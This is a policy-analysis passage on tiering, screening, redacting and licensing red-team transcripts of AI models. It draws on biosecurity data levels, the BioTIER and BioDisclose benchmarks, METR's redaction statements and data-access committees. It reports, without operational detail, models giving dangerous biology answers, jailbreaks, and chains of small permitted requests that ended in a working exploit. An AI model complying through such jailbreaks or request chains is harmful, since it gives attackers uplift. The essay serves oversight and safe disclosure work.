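After the legal checks, a custodian might still hold one transcript in which a model refuses to write a scam email and another in which a model works out a missing step in a laboratory protocol. The same licence cannot suit both. Terms like Cambridge's are too strict for the refusal, because a researcher would need a university's signature to read it, and too loose for the protocol, because the researcher could then download it to a laptop. Terms strict enough for the protocol would mean that hardly anyone could read the refusals, which make up much of the evidence for a company's published score.

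The custodian therefore needs tiers based on what each transcript contains. Charnock and colleagues' proposed access levels don't help with this, because they depend on how much a company shows an evaluator. The two most useful models come from biology.

### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues call their five tiers Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, and also set them out in the journal *Science* in February 2026. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on such data, which Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares to the rules for health records. Each level depends on what the data could teach an AI model:

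| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None, though the holder may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accreditation of each user's identity |
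| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that are likely to infect humans spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than the known strains | Screening of users before access |

Bloomfield and colleagues have doubts about these categories. They rank functional data, such as measurements of how a mutation changes a virus, above plain genetic sequences because they assume that a model learns abilities closely related to the information in its training data. But several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and spread. If models can generalise that well, BDL-1 data could give them abilities that the scheme associates with BDL-3, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise the scheme.

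The definitions are also vague. Each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something, and the same paper criticises American research policies for making scientists apply that phrase. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board of experts to write more objective rules, which might list particular virus families and quantities of data.

Transcripts are in one respect harder to classify than biological data, because a tester doesn't know what the model will reply. A biologist can usually classify a dataset before collecting it, since the experiment's design determines what kind of data it will produce. The custodian can give a whole round of testing a provisional tier based on its topic, but a person or a program has to check the replies before the tier is final.

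### BioTIER's three sets of questions

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also evaluates Anthropic's models, has drawn similar lines for what chatbots should answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 542 questions written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Each question went through three rounds of review and needed the reviewers' agreement.

| Set | Questions | Example | Who should get an answer |
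|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | How to get round the checks that DNA manufacturers make on orders | Nobody, except specially vetted researchers who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Detailed methods for engineering viruses | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and basic questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

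BioTIER's middle set is helpful for licensing because it identifies material that is too risky for the public but that working scientists need. However, BioTIER classifies questions, and a custodian has to classify whole exchanges. A refusal is fairly safe to read even when the question comes from the most dangerous set, while a reply to an innocent question can disclose dangerous information.

SecureBio releases the benchmark in tiers. It published the models' scores, and organisations that want the questions for legitimate testing can apply for them. It withheld the name of one Catastrophe Avoidance theme because most of the 52 models it tested answered every question on that theme.

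### Four tiers for transcripts

The scheme below borrows from both proposals. It is an illustration, not an established standard.

| Tier | Example | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | A model refuses to write a scam email | Anyone |
| Licensed | A model writes the email after a trick that the company has since blocked | Researchers who sign a data-sharing agreement |
| Locked environment | A trick that still gets a current model to write working malware | Licensees working inside a trusted research environment |
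| Not shared | A model works out an unpublished step in making a virus more dangerous | The few staff who have to handle it, and the responsible government body |

A reviewer can place most transcripts with four questions, stopping as soon as one of them settles the tier:

1. Is it specific? Look for steps that someone could follow to cause serious harm, or a method that got a model to provide them. If there are none, make the transcript public.
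2. Is it correct? If the steps or the method would not work, license the transcript. If an expert can't tell without doing an experiment, assume that they would work.
3. Are the steps hard to find elsewhere? If so, put the transcript in the locked environment, or don't share it at all if the steps could help someone kill large numbers of people.
4. Does the method still work on a deployed model? If so, use the locked environment until the company fixes the model. Otherwise, license the transcript.

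These questions cover only harmful instructions and jailbreaks. A transcript that contains trade secrets or test questions still in use should go in the licensed tier or a stricter one, even if the model refused.

Most transcripts will need only the first question, which rarely takes an expert to answer, though the second often does. BioTIER's automated graders check only whether a reply contains what the user asked for, so a wrong protocol counts the same as a right one. A custodian could use a similar grader for the first question but not for the second.

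A custodian could get the third question wrong by concluding from DeepSeek-V3.1's BioTIER results that almost everything in its transcripts is easy to find. The model, which anyone can download, gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 BioTIER questions that models should refuse, but the graders ignored accuracy, so nobody knows how many of those answers were right. A better test is to put the tester's question to several downloadable models and have an expert compare their answers with the one in the transcript.

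To answer the fourth question, the custodian should test the method on other companies' models as well as the one in the transcript. It can ignore downloadable models, since their safeguards are easy to remove.

### Moving transcripts between tiers

The answers to these questions change, so the tiers have to change with them. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposes keeping a specific weakness in a model private until the company fixes it or a preset period ends, such as 12 months. A deadline is reasonable for a jailbreak because it gives the company a reason to fix the model, but it is not reasonable for a laboratory protocol. The custodian should move a protocol to a less restricted tier only when people can easily find the same information elsewhere.

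Safeguards can also get weaker. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on July 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous questions rose by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's fell by 12. The tests used plain questions rather than jailbreaks, but an old jailbreak could presumably start working again in the same way. The custodian should retest the jailbreak just before downgrading its transcript, and occasionally afterwards.

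If a licensed transcript becomes dangerous again, the custodian can move it to the locked environment and ask licensees to delete their copies, but it can't recall a public transcript. It would therefore be sensible to let one reviewer move a transcript to a stricter tier but require two to make it public.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for restricting research material that a custodian could adapt. A committee would write down:

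- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- which level of restriction applies
- when, or under what condition, to reconsider.

If any of these is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. A public log would list the members who signed, the type of material and the review date. Outsiders could challenge an entry, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case would then decide. Completing a form for every transcript would be too much paperwork, but a custodian could complete one for each group of similar transcripts.

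Reviews also need deadlines. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use genetic data, and that scientists can rarely appeal. If a custodian misses a review date, a jailbreak that no longer works could move automatically to a less restricted tier, while instructions for causing harm stay in their current tier.

Sometimes the custodian will have to act within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) supports their framework but doubts that this exception would work in time. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on January 10, 2020, and companies were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A committee would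 have had to lift the restrictions before it knew how serious the outbreak was.

Something similar could happen with transcripts if criminals began using a jailbreak that the custodian had kept in the locked environment. Other AI companies would need the transcript quickly to protect their own models. The custodian should decide in advance who can approve an emergency release, which would send the transcript to those companies' security teams without making it public.

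### Screening 10,000 transcripts

Suppose a company gives a custodian 10,000 transcripts. If experts read them all, they would make 7,000 public, license 2,400, put 550 in the locked environment and not share the other 50. At 15 minutes each, the review would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

An automated screen would save most of that time. Say that it catches 95% of the 600 transcripts in the top two tiers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,400. It then flags 570 + 470 = 1,040 transcripts for people to read, and misses 30 dangerous ones. A second, independent screen checks everything that the first one passed. If it catches 80% of the 30, it leaves 6. It will also raise false alarms, and at the same 5% rate the numbers come to this:

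| | Top two tiers | Other transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |
| First screen flags | 570 | 470 | 1,040 |
| Second screen flags | 24 | 447 | 471 |
| Neither screen flags | 6 | 8,483 | 8,489 |

People would have to read 1,511 transcripts, or about 15% of the collection. This takes 378 hours.

Even six mistakes in 10,000 could include one of the worst 50 transcripts. If the worst 50 are as easy to miss as the other 550, each has a 5% × 20% = 1% chance of getting past both screens, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The worst transcripts might be easier to spot because they are more blatant, or harder because a new technique doesn't resemble earlier examples.

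The custodian should therefore not publish every transcript that passes the screens. It could license these transcripts first and publish only those that a further check identifies as plain refusals, which are much easier to recognise than dangerous instructions. A dangerous transcript that passed the screens would then probably reach a few hundred licensees instead of the whole internet.

The result also depends on how precisely the custodian has measured its screen's catch rate. Suppose experts test the screen on 100 transcripts they know to be dangerous, and it catches 95. The 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 89% to 98%, so the first screen could plausibly miss from 13 to 67 of the 600.

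The weakest assumption is that the second screen's errors are independent of the first's. If both screens are language models, they may well miss the same things. In BioTIER, the four models that refused most reliably still answered some dangerous questions they should have refused, and 42% to 45% of each model's mistakes were on a single theme, which SecureBio did not name. All four were Claude models, but most of the other models, which came from several companies, answered every question on that theme. This is only indirect evidence about screening, because a model might answer a question and still flag the answer as dangerous if asked. But suppose that 20 of the 30 transcripts missed by the first screen are on a subject that the second screen also misses. If the second screen catches 80% of the other ten, 22 dangerous transcripts get through instead of six.

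An easy way to check for this is to have experts read a random sample of the transcripts the first screen passed. If the screen works as expected, 30 of those 8,960 transcripts are dangerous, so a sample of 300 should contain about one. If the experts find five, the screen is almost certainly missing far more than 30, and the custodian should fix it before releasing anything.

### Embarrassing results

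Companies have a reason to put embarrassing transcripts in too strict a tier, and some proposed rules make this easier. The Frontier Model Forum would let the tier depend on the result, so a company whose model crosses a danger threshold might publish little more than the overall level of risk. Withholding details makes sense for dangerous instructions, but if companies withhold everything else too, the public will learn least when the results are worst. According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, partly so that outsiders can check the claim.

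One remedy is to fix the criteria before anyone sees the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that one company give more detail on this, so that less depends on its discretion. Navaie's form would also help, because a company has to describe a threat before it can restrict anything. The makers of the crossword chatbot, for example, would have to explain how a malicious reader could misuse a crossword hint. However, Navaie would sometimes let a company's own safety team replace the outside expert, and a custodian should not allow this for embarrassing transcripts.

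A stronger remedy is to penalize secrecy. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would publish their evidence if doing so were safe, and otherwise show it to a confidential panel. If even the panel could not see it, authors could mention the result but not use it to claim that a model was safe enough to release. Reviewers could move evidence to a more open tier, and the conference could reject a paper whose authors had asked for confidential review in bad faith.

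Under this rule, a company would gain much less from hiding a transcript. But the rule would penalise companies with good reasons for secrecy, and might tempt them to put dangerous transcripts in a looser tier to keep making the claim. Companies could also avoid the rule by publishing their results in system cards, which conference reviewers don't check. A custodian could apply the same principle to system cards by publishing how many of the transcripts behind each claim are in each tier. Readers would then know when a claim depended mostly on evidence nobody outside could see.

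### Disagreements between reviewers

Honest experts also disagree about what is dangerous. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that their categories involve subjective judgement, even after three rounds of review. The Frontier Model Forum's experts could not agree whether to publish the techniques that testers use to get the most out of a model. Many wanted to publish, but without a consensus the Forum put the techniques in its middle tier, for trusted networks.

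If the stricter reviewer's decision always stands, the custodian will restrict too much. Suppose each reviewer confirms one in ten false alarms. A single reviewer would restrict 47 of the first screen's 470 false alarms. Under this rule, two reviewers judging separately would restrict 89, because a mistake by either one is enough.

When two reviewers disagree on a tier, it is better to apply the stricter one temporarily and have a third reviewer decide by a fixed date. The reviewers should also record which of the four questions they disagreed on. The custodian needs a specialist to settle whether a protocol is correct, but someone can check whether it is available elsewhere by searching for it.

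### Harmless pieces that combine

Transcripts that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. In Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1, for example, some series of small, permitted requests ended in a working exploit. A reviewer who saw only one request at a time might have licensed them all. *From capability uplift to capability governance* makes a similar point about AI in biology, where new abilities can emerge when people combine data, models and other components.

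The custodian can reduce this risk by grouping transcripts by tester and task, and assigning each group a tier based on its combined contents. A chemist's ten questions about ten steps of one procedure would then be assessed together. However, some harmless transcripts will end up in the locked environment because of others in their group.

Grouping will still miss combinations of different testers' work. The custodian cannot check all of these, because even the 2,400 licensed transcripts in the example form about 2.9 million pairs, and a dangerous combination might need three or more transcripts. But when the custodian adds a transcript to the licensed tier, it can search for others on the same procedure and have an expert read them together. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest watching for users who access unusual combinations of datasets, which could reveal a dangerous one that the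 reviewers missed.

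## Redacting transcripts and testing what is lost

A transcript that is too dangerous to license in full may be safe to license after the custodian removes a few lines. Redaction lets the custodian share the rest with more people instead of moving the whole transcript to a stricter tier. But the lines that most need removing are often the ones that show what harm the model did, so removing them makes the published score harder to check.

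### Between full text and silence

In the crossword example, the chatbot's refusal came with a hint that gave the answer away, and the reply scored 3 out of 5. With the full text, a reader can decide whether 3 was fair. The custodian could also release the record in four reduced forms:

| Form | What the reader gets | What they can find out | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage cut | The prompt, the refusal and a gap where the hint was | How the tester asked, and that the model kept talking after it refused | Whether the hint gave the answer away |
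| Passage described | The same, with "[hint that identifies the word]" in the gap | What kind of help the model gave | Whether the description is accurate |
| Scores and metadata | Model version, category and score, with no text | How often each version fails, and in which categories | Whether any score is right |
| Summary | "PuzzleBot rarely gives away answers" | The company's conclusion | How the company reached it |

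The best way to redact a transcript depends on the research question. Someone studying how testers disguise their requests needs the prompts but few of the replies, while someone checking scores needs the replies but may not need the wording of a jailbreak that still works. A custodian could prepare a separate version for each purpose, as long as nobody gets both and combines them.

Replacing a record with a summary loses the most information. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. Five had first given other answers, and when Anthropic followed up, one of the five never directly answered the question. An anonymous list of the final answers would have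 shown this. METR also saw the questionnaire, on which the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as a no.

### BioDisclose's release policy

Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, combine several of these forms. They sent 480 prompts about dangerous or unethical biology to five AI systems. The prompts are variations on 24 scenarios, presented as academic writing, historical research, role-play or a list of smaller questions. A program graded the 2,400 replies on four levels, and the plan for releasing each reply depends on its level:

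| Level | What the reply contains | Replies | Planned release |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A refusal, or nothing because the system blocked the request | 1,411 | Generally public after routine screening |
| L1 | General ideas | 123 | Generally public after routine screening |
| L2 | Some specific materials, quantities or steps | 809 | Public, but may need redaction |
| L3 | A complete procedure | 57 | Controlled access at most |

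The levels measure how specific a reply is, not whether it is correct, so some of the 57 withheld procedures may be useless to an attacker.

The public release will also include the grading rules, the analysis code, sanitised descriptions of the scenarios, and prompt templates with placeholders for the dangerous parts. Zhu and colleagues can release the labels for each reply even when they withhold its text.

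Those labels let an outsider redo much of the analysis. For example, OpenAI's safeguards blocked 93 of the requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhu and colleagues count these as refusals and find that the system gave detailed help 21.5% of the time. An outsider who disagrees can exclude them and get 26.6%. An outsider can also account for the similarity between prompts from the same scenario. Claude Sonnet 5 gave detailed help 9.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 3.1% to 16.7%. Treating the 480 prompts as independent would wrongly narrow this interval to between 6.6% and 11.7%.

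However, nobody can check a label or try the original prompt on a new model with only a placeholder. To do either, researchers have to apply for controlled access, giving their purpose, intended use, institution and plan for handling the data. Approved users must agree not to pass the material on, use it for "capability enhancement" or reproduce sensitive content in public. They may get only the part they need.

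These terms are similar to Cambridge's, but stricter about quotation. Zhu and colleagues do not say who would judge the applications or what would happen to someone who broke the agreement. The policy is only a plan, so it provides no evidence yet of whether users would comply.

### What automated redaction misses

A custodian with thousands of transcripts will want a program to find the passages to remove. BioDisclose's grading program, which checks for signs of practical detail such as quantities, equipment and ordered steps, gives some idea of how well this might work. On 250 replies that two people had also graded, it flagged 91% of those with detailed help. It tended to miss useful information that contained no numbers, and sometimes flagged ordinary scientific quantities as instructions.

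Redaction is harder than grading because the program has to find every dangerous passage instead of just detecting that a reply contains one. Zhu and colleagues list five critical details for each scenario. If a reply contained all five and a program had an independent 91% chance of finding each, it would remove all five only about 62% of the time (0.91⁵).

A language model might recognise a dangerous step described in ordinary words, but it could refuse to redact the transcript. Zhu and colleagues tried a safety-trained model as a judge and did not rely on its grades, partly because such a model may decline to assess sensitive content. If a redaction tool refuses to process a transcript, the custodian should send it to a person.

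Programs do better with information in a fixed format. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for accidental internet access, the first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts containing signs such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. A custodian could remove email addresses and passwords in much the same way, but laboratory steps have no standard format to search for.

Removing every dangerous detail may not help if the reader can work out what is missing. An experienced baker will guess the oven temperature if a cake recipe omits it. Before releasing a redacted protocol, the custodian should ask an expert and a current AI model to restore the missing details, and repeat the test as models improve.

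### Removing testers' identities

Researchers can also easily overestimate how well a dataset hides the people in it. In *Putting Privacy to the Test*, Jansen, Ulmann and colleagues (2026) tried to re-identify participants in their own data from an earlier study, for which they had recruited 12 privacy experts through a freelancing website. One researcher replaced the participants' personal codewords with random numbers, and a colleague then tried to identify the participants. The colleague found four of their full names by searching the website for people with uncommon characteristics. Those four had listed the study as work experience on their profiles, which confirmed the matches, and the colleague could then see how well each had performed.

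The researchers replaced countries with broader regions and separated personal details from the results. A second attacker spent about eight hours on the new version and identified two participants from countries they had overlooked in an accompanying file. This attacker could not link anyone to their results with certainty, though participation times and writing style gave some clues. The researchers then removed the times and the remaining countries. They kept the website's name because readers needed it to judge the study.

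This was a small test by colleagues, but AI companies also hire outside specialists as testers, and some probably list the work on their profiles. The description "Portuguese virologist who tested the model in March" may fit only one person. "Biologist with a doctorate" is safer, and readers can still see that the tester knew the subject.

Writing style is harder to hide because the prompts are the tester's own words, and a custodian that rewrites them can no longer be sure the model would have given the same reply. Researchers also need to know which transcripts came from the same tester, because one person may account for most of the successful attacks. But a code that links 200 transcripts gives anyone trying to identify the tester a lot of writing to compare with public posts. The custodian could publish the number of successes per tester and give the codes only to licensees who need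 them.

### METR's redaction statements

Someone who has read the removed text can at least tell other readers whether it mattered. METR does this when it publishes work based on a company's confidential information. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, for instance, Sato of METR listed the redactions, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

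METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain several kinds of statement:

| Review | What METR stated | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| March, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic cut five passages from its report, and they had little influence on METR's conclusions | The cut passages are unlikely to settle a disagreement with METR |
| May, on automated research | There were no redactions to assess, but Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence | Outsiders cannot check some of the main evidence, even though nothing is blacked out |
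| October, on misalignment | Anthropic redacted nothing in METR's review | METR was able to publish the conclusions it reached |
| November, on automated research | METR's review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions | Readers can see where hidden evidence mattered |

The March statement is the most detailed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR assesses what kind of information Anthropic cut, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had labelled four of the five cuts as intellectual property. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and thought that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside.

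But this statement covers only what Anthropic cut from its report. METR also asked more than two dozen questions, and the private answers changed some of its judgements. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the lack of information about this scan a significant problem, but downgraded it to a minor one after Anthropic told it more, including that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published these answers. A custodian that wants a similar statement about transcripts should ask the evaluator to cover what the company left out of the collection as well as what it blacked out.

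The statement should sometimes make readers less confident. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR then listed what it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

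Small differences in wording can also hide uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public wording was consistent with that estimate but omitted the possibility of a higher figure.

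When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR acknowledges the limits of its statements. In its report on four AI companies, it noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgement subjective. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. Any of the four could also have withdrawn without the public knowing. Redactions that don't affect METR's conclusions may still matter to others. The reasoning extracts cut from the GPT-5 report made no difference to METR's conclusions, but they could be the main evidence for a researcher who studies how models reason.

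### Measuring the loss

With a collection of transcripts, a custodian can measure what redaction removes instead of relying on one evaluator's opinion. Suppose reviewers read 200 original transcripts and judge 60 of them harmful. A second group reads redacted versions of the same 200 and judges 42 harmful, all of them among the original 60. Readers of the redacted set can no longer confirm 18 of the 60 harmful verdicts, a loss of 30%. They would also put the model's harm rate at 21% (42 of 200) instead of 30% (60 of 200), which makes the company look better than it should.

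The 30% is a rough figure, because it comes from only 60 harmful transcripts. The 95% interval runs from about 20% to 43%.

The custodian should compare the verdicts on each transcript, not just the totals. Suppose the second group confirmed only 36 of the 60 but also judged six harmless transcripts harmful, perhaps because a blacked-out passage looks sinister. The total would still be 42, but the group would have missed 24 of the 60, a loss of 40%.

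Reviewers also disagree about identical text, so a third group should read the originals. If it confirms 54 of the 60, disagreement explains 10 percentage points of the loss and redaction the other 20. The groups should not share members, because anyone who has read an original may remember the redacted text. A clear grading scale would help keep disagreement low. The two people who graded BioDisclose replies reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

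Reviewers should be able to answer "can't tell". If 15 of the 18 lost verdicts become "can't tell" and three become "harmless", the three are more serious, because redaction misled those reviewers rather than leaving them unsure.

The custodian could then fill the gaps with descriptions of the removed text and repeat the test. More reviewers would probably agree with the original verdicts, but a reviewer who calls a reply harmful after reading "[gives a usable dose]" is mostly trusting the person who wrote the description. That person should therefore not know the original verdict, and an outside expert should compare a sample of the descriptions with the full text.

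The custodian should publish the loss for each subject, because an average can hide large differences. For example, 40 of the 60 harmful transcripts might be about scams and 20 about biology. If redaction lost two of the scam verdicts and 16 of the biology verdicts, the loss would be 5% for scams and 80% for biology, but 30% overall. The redacted scam transcripts would be good enough for most research, but anyone checking the biology scores would need the originals.

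## Choosing the licensees and the body that approves them

However carefully a custodian redacts its transcripts, some researchers will need the originals. Someone has to check who these researchers are, what they want the data for and whether they can keep it safe.

### What vetting can detect

The custodian first confirms that applicants are who they claim to be, for instance by checking a passport and calling their university. This screens out impostors and people on sanctions lists, but it doesn't cover the colleagues who will also read the files. When the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) approves a scientist's request for genetic data, the staff and trainees whom the scientist directly supervises also get access (NIH, 2018). The International Cancer Genome Consortium is stricter. Its agreement must list each person who handles the data, and licensees have 30 days to update the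 list, according to *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019).

Next, the custodian looks at the applicant's institution. As with the Cambridge licence, an affiliation gives the custodian a university to hold accountable for a leak, but it is little evidence of what the applicant intends. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial.

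A project description helps the custodian turn down applicants who ask for everything or can't explain why they need the data. But someone with bad intentions can write a good proposal, and an honest applicant may not know what to ask for. Learned and colleagues waited a few months for permission to use one cancer dataset, then found that it held the wrong kind of genetic data. The data they wanted was in another, mislabelled dataset. A custodian could reduce this problem by publishing a catalogue that lists how many transcripts it holds for each subject, model version and tier.

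Many custodians also require approval from a university ethics board. These boards exist to protect the people whom researchers study, so they are well placed to judge whether a project could expose a tester's identity, but poorly placed to judge uplift. Under US federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study. A board may also decide that a project needs no review if the transcripts identify nobody. Bloomfield and colleagues add that board members already have to weigh the costs and benefits of studies far outside their expertise.

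The custodian should still require ethics approval where people could be identified, but it should put the uplift question to a small panel of specialists. The panel would mainly ask whether the project could succeed with transcripts from a less dangerous tier. It wouldn't have to reassess every transcript, because they are already sorted into tiers by how dangerous they are.

Security is easier to check because there are published standards for it. Since January 2025, NIH has required recipients of its genetic data to keep it on systems that meet a federal standard. The University of California San Diego cannot approve a request until the applicant's systems comply, according to its page *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*. A compliant system protects well against hackers but does not stop a licensee from photographing the screen.

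Finally, applicants declare their funding and commercial interests. These declarations can reveal that an applicant works for a rival or takes money from the company they want to scrutinise, but they depend mostly on the applicant's honesty. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica through a private company. A custodian that had checked only Kogan's university post would have missed the company. But a ban on all commercial ties would exclude many of the best applicants, since AI researchers have often worked for AI companies or received grants or free computing credits from them. It would be better for applicants to disclose such ties and for the custodian to judge each one.

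None of these checks is a good test of intent, and adding one would turn away many honest applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply and two of them plan to misuse the transcripts. An interview that catches half of the malicious applicants and wrongly fails 5% of the honest ones would reject one malicious person and about 50 honest ones, and admit the other malicious person. The custodian should assume that a few malicious applicants will get licenses, and limit how much harm any one of them could do.

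### Vetted researchers in Europe

The EU has a system in which someone other than the company decides who sees its data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can request internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect that October. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, lists seven conditions. Applicants must show that they:

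- belong to a research organisation
- are independent of commercial interests
- have disclosed who funds the research
- can keep the data secure and confidential
- need this data, for this length of time
- are studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or measures against them
- will publish their results free of charge.

The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, usually Ireland, makes the decision. It has 80 working days, but can take longer if it gives reasons. It also decides how the researcher will get access. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would create a significant vulnerability. Commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions, but not an automatic refusal.

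A company that still disagrees can request mediation at its own expense, which can add as many as 65 working days. The regulator doesn't have to take part, and its decision stands if the mediation fails. The regulation contains no similar procedure for a researcher whose application is rejected.

Applicants have found the conditions hard to meet. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot, warned of significant barriers. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) described how their team of three from two Dutch universities was refused TikTok data for a study of paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot, but the Irish regulator found that their application failed five of the seven conditions. It did not accept their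 proof of university employment because the documents were not in English or Irish.

The team had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was only advisory. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and think such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. They advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers, security officers and data protection officers from the start. That much preparation would be reasonable for transcripts in a locked environment, but excessive for a licensed transcript of a scam email.

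Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official had said regulators were getting closer to granting access. But in September they had still approved none, according to Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, whose talk Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search*. The system was less than a year old, so this may partly reflect a slow start.

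Article 40 might eventually cover some red-team transcripts. On August 31, 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that the obligations start in January 2027 and that it is unsettled how far the rules will reach beyond ChatGPT's search function. A researcher could plausibly request OpenAI's tests of whether ChatGPT's search finds illegal content, but would have a harder time getting the biology transcripts.

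### The NIH's data-access committees

The NIH's committees are much older and have approved far more requests. By July 2018 they had granted 42,292 requests for datasets in dbGaP, a database of genetic and health information. NIH employees sit on the committees. Some committees serve a single institute, and others serve a group of institutes with similar research goals (NIH, *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)*).

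Scientists mostly complain about delays. Learned and colleagues, who used several repositories besides the NIH's, found that a straightforward application took two to three months on average, and a complicated one up to six. Some of that time went to review by their own university's lawyers. A researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital told NIH that several of the agency's committees took one to three business days, but that a committee at the National Cancer Institute took two months despite a target of 21 business days. In an older survey, *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, however, 75% of respondents had received their data in under five months, and 34% agreed that applying was easy.

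Bloomfield and colleagues report a more serious complaint, that some decisions seem arbitrary or meant to block research the committee dislikes. This complaint is less well documented than the delays, but appeals are so rare that a scientist with a good case would have trouble proving it. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* tells rejected applicants to revise the request and resubmit it, which helps someone who left out a form but not someone whose project the committee dislikes.

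Committees also use different voting rules. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of committee members, found that 41% of committees require unanimity and another 41% a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each wrongly rejects 10% of good applications and spots 70% of bad ones. If all three must approve, the committee rejects 97% of bad applications but also 27% of good ones. With a majority vote, it rejects 78% of bad applications and only 3% of good ones. A custodian could use a majority vote for licensed transcripts and require unanimity for the locked environment, where rejected applicants could appeal in case the committee has turned away a good application.

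Reviewers need time for this work as well. In the same survey, 71% of members said serving on the committee was not in their job description, and 17% of committees received more than 100 requests a month. A custodian that relies on volunteers will probably miss its deadlines.

### Should a company choose its own scrutineers?

AI companies currently choose most of the outsiders who read their transcripts, including embedded evaluators. They have a serious security argument for keeping this power. Outsiders could leak what they see, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could also use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. The company knows its systems best and would have to repair the damage after a leak. An outside board that approved the wrong person would suffer much less of the harm.

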